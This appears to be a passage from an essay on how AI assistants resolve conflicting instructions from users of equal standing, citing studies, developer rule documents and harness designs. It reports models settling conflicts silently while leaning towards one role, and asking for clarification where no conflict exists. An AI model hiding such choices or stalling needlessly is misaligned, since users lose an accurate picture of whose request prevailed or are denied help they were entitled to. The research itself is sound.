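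Operators may not notice when such tactics work. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, at most 2.92 per cent of the replies that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned a conflict or hedged. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models whose prompts gave them two opposing roles with equal authority often settled the conflict without telling the user, and some of their answers leaned systematically towards one role. Telling models to point out conflicts doesn't fully solve this, because *ConInstruct* (2025) found that they then asked for clarification even when there was no conflict.

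The models may also choose how to combine people's preferences. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026), several people's ratings supported different joint choices depending on how the ratings were combined. When the prompt did not specify who should decide how to combine them, models recommended an option. When it left that decision to the users, the models overwhelmingly handed it back to them.

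Operators may exaggerate their priorities even when they do not know how the model combines them. Suppose a model might either add up everyone's ratings or protect whoever is least satisfied. An operator who rates her favourite at 10 and everything else at 0 improves her favourite's chances under both rules. Written requests also have no maximum, so an operator who has called one request urgent can call the next one critical. If every department did this, a model that responded to emphasis would have little basis for telling which requests mattered, and anyone who judged disagreement by the tone of the messages would overestimate it.

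### Whose instructions prevail

AI developers publish rules for some of these conflicts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by source, with OpenAI's own first, then those of developers who build products on its models, then those of end users. All end users rank equally, and a later message overrides an earlier one of the same rank. If two departments give a shared assistant conflicting instructions as ordinary users, it should therefore follow the more recent one. This gives each department a reason to keep repeating its instructions, though it doesn't have to exaggerate them.

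Models may not follow this rule closely. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the document. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's open-weight models followed the later of two separate messages only about 47 per cent of the time. However, one of the two instructions was a note from an earlier session, which a model could reasonably treat as out of date.

Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* distinguishes between Anthropic, businesses that build on its models, and end users. It generally favors good judgment over strict rules, except where a lack of firm commitments "would create exploitable incentives for manipulation". Conflicts between users of equal standing seem to fit that exception, because any judgment about whose need is greater depends largely on what the users write.

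*Harness-MU* (2026) describes a system that fixes each user's authority outside the language model. The model plans how to handle conflicting requests but must not change their order of priority. It follows the users with the most authority and accommodates the others only where their requests are compatible. This should stop users from gaining authority through forceful wording, but it doesn't help when all users have the same authority. Users may also overstate how compatible their requests are.

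A company whose five departments have equal standing could instead collect their weights separately, combine them with one of the truthful rules described earlier, and give the assistant only the result. The wording of a request could then no longer affect the official weights, but the assistant would still have to apply them. Laddha and colleagues tested models on instructions tagged with explicit priorities. Their data rule out a success rate of 95 per cent among usable replies for any of the models, even with only two levels of priority. Departments could therefore still gain from how they word their everyday requests.
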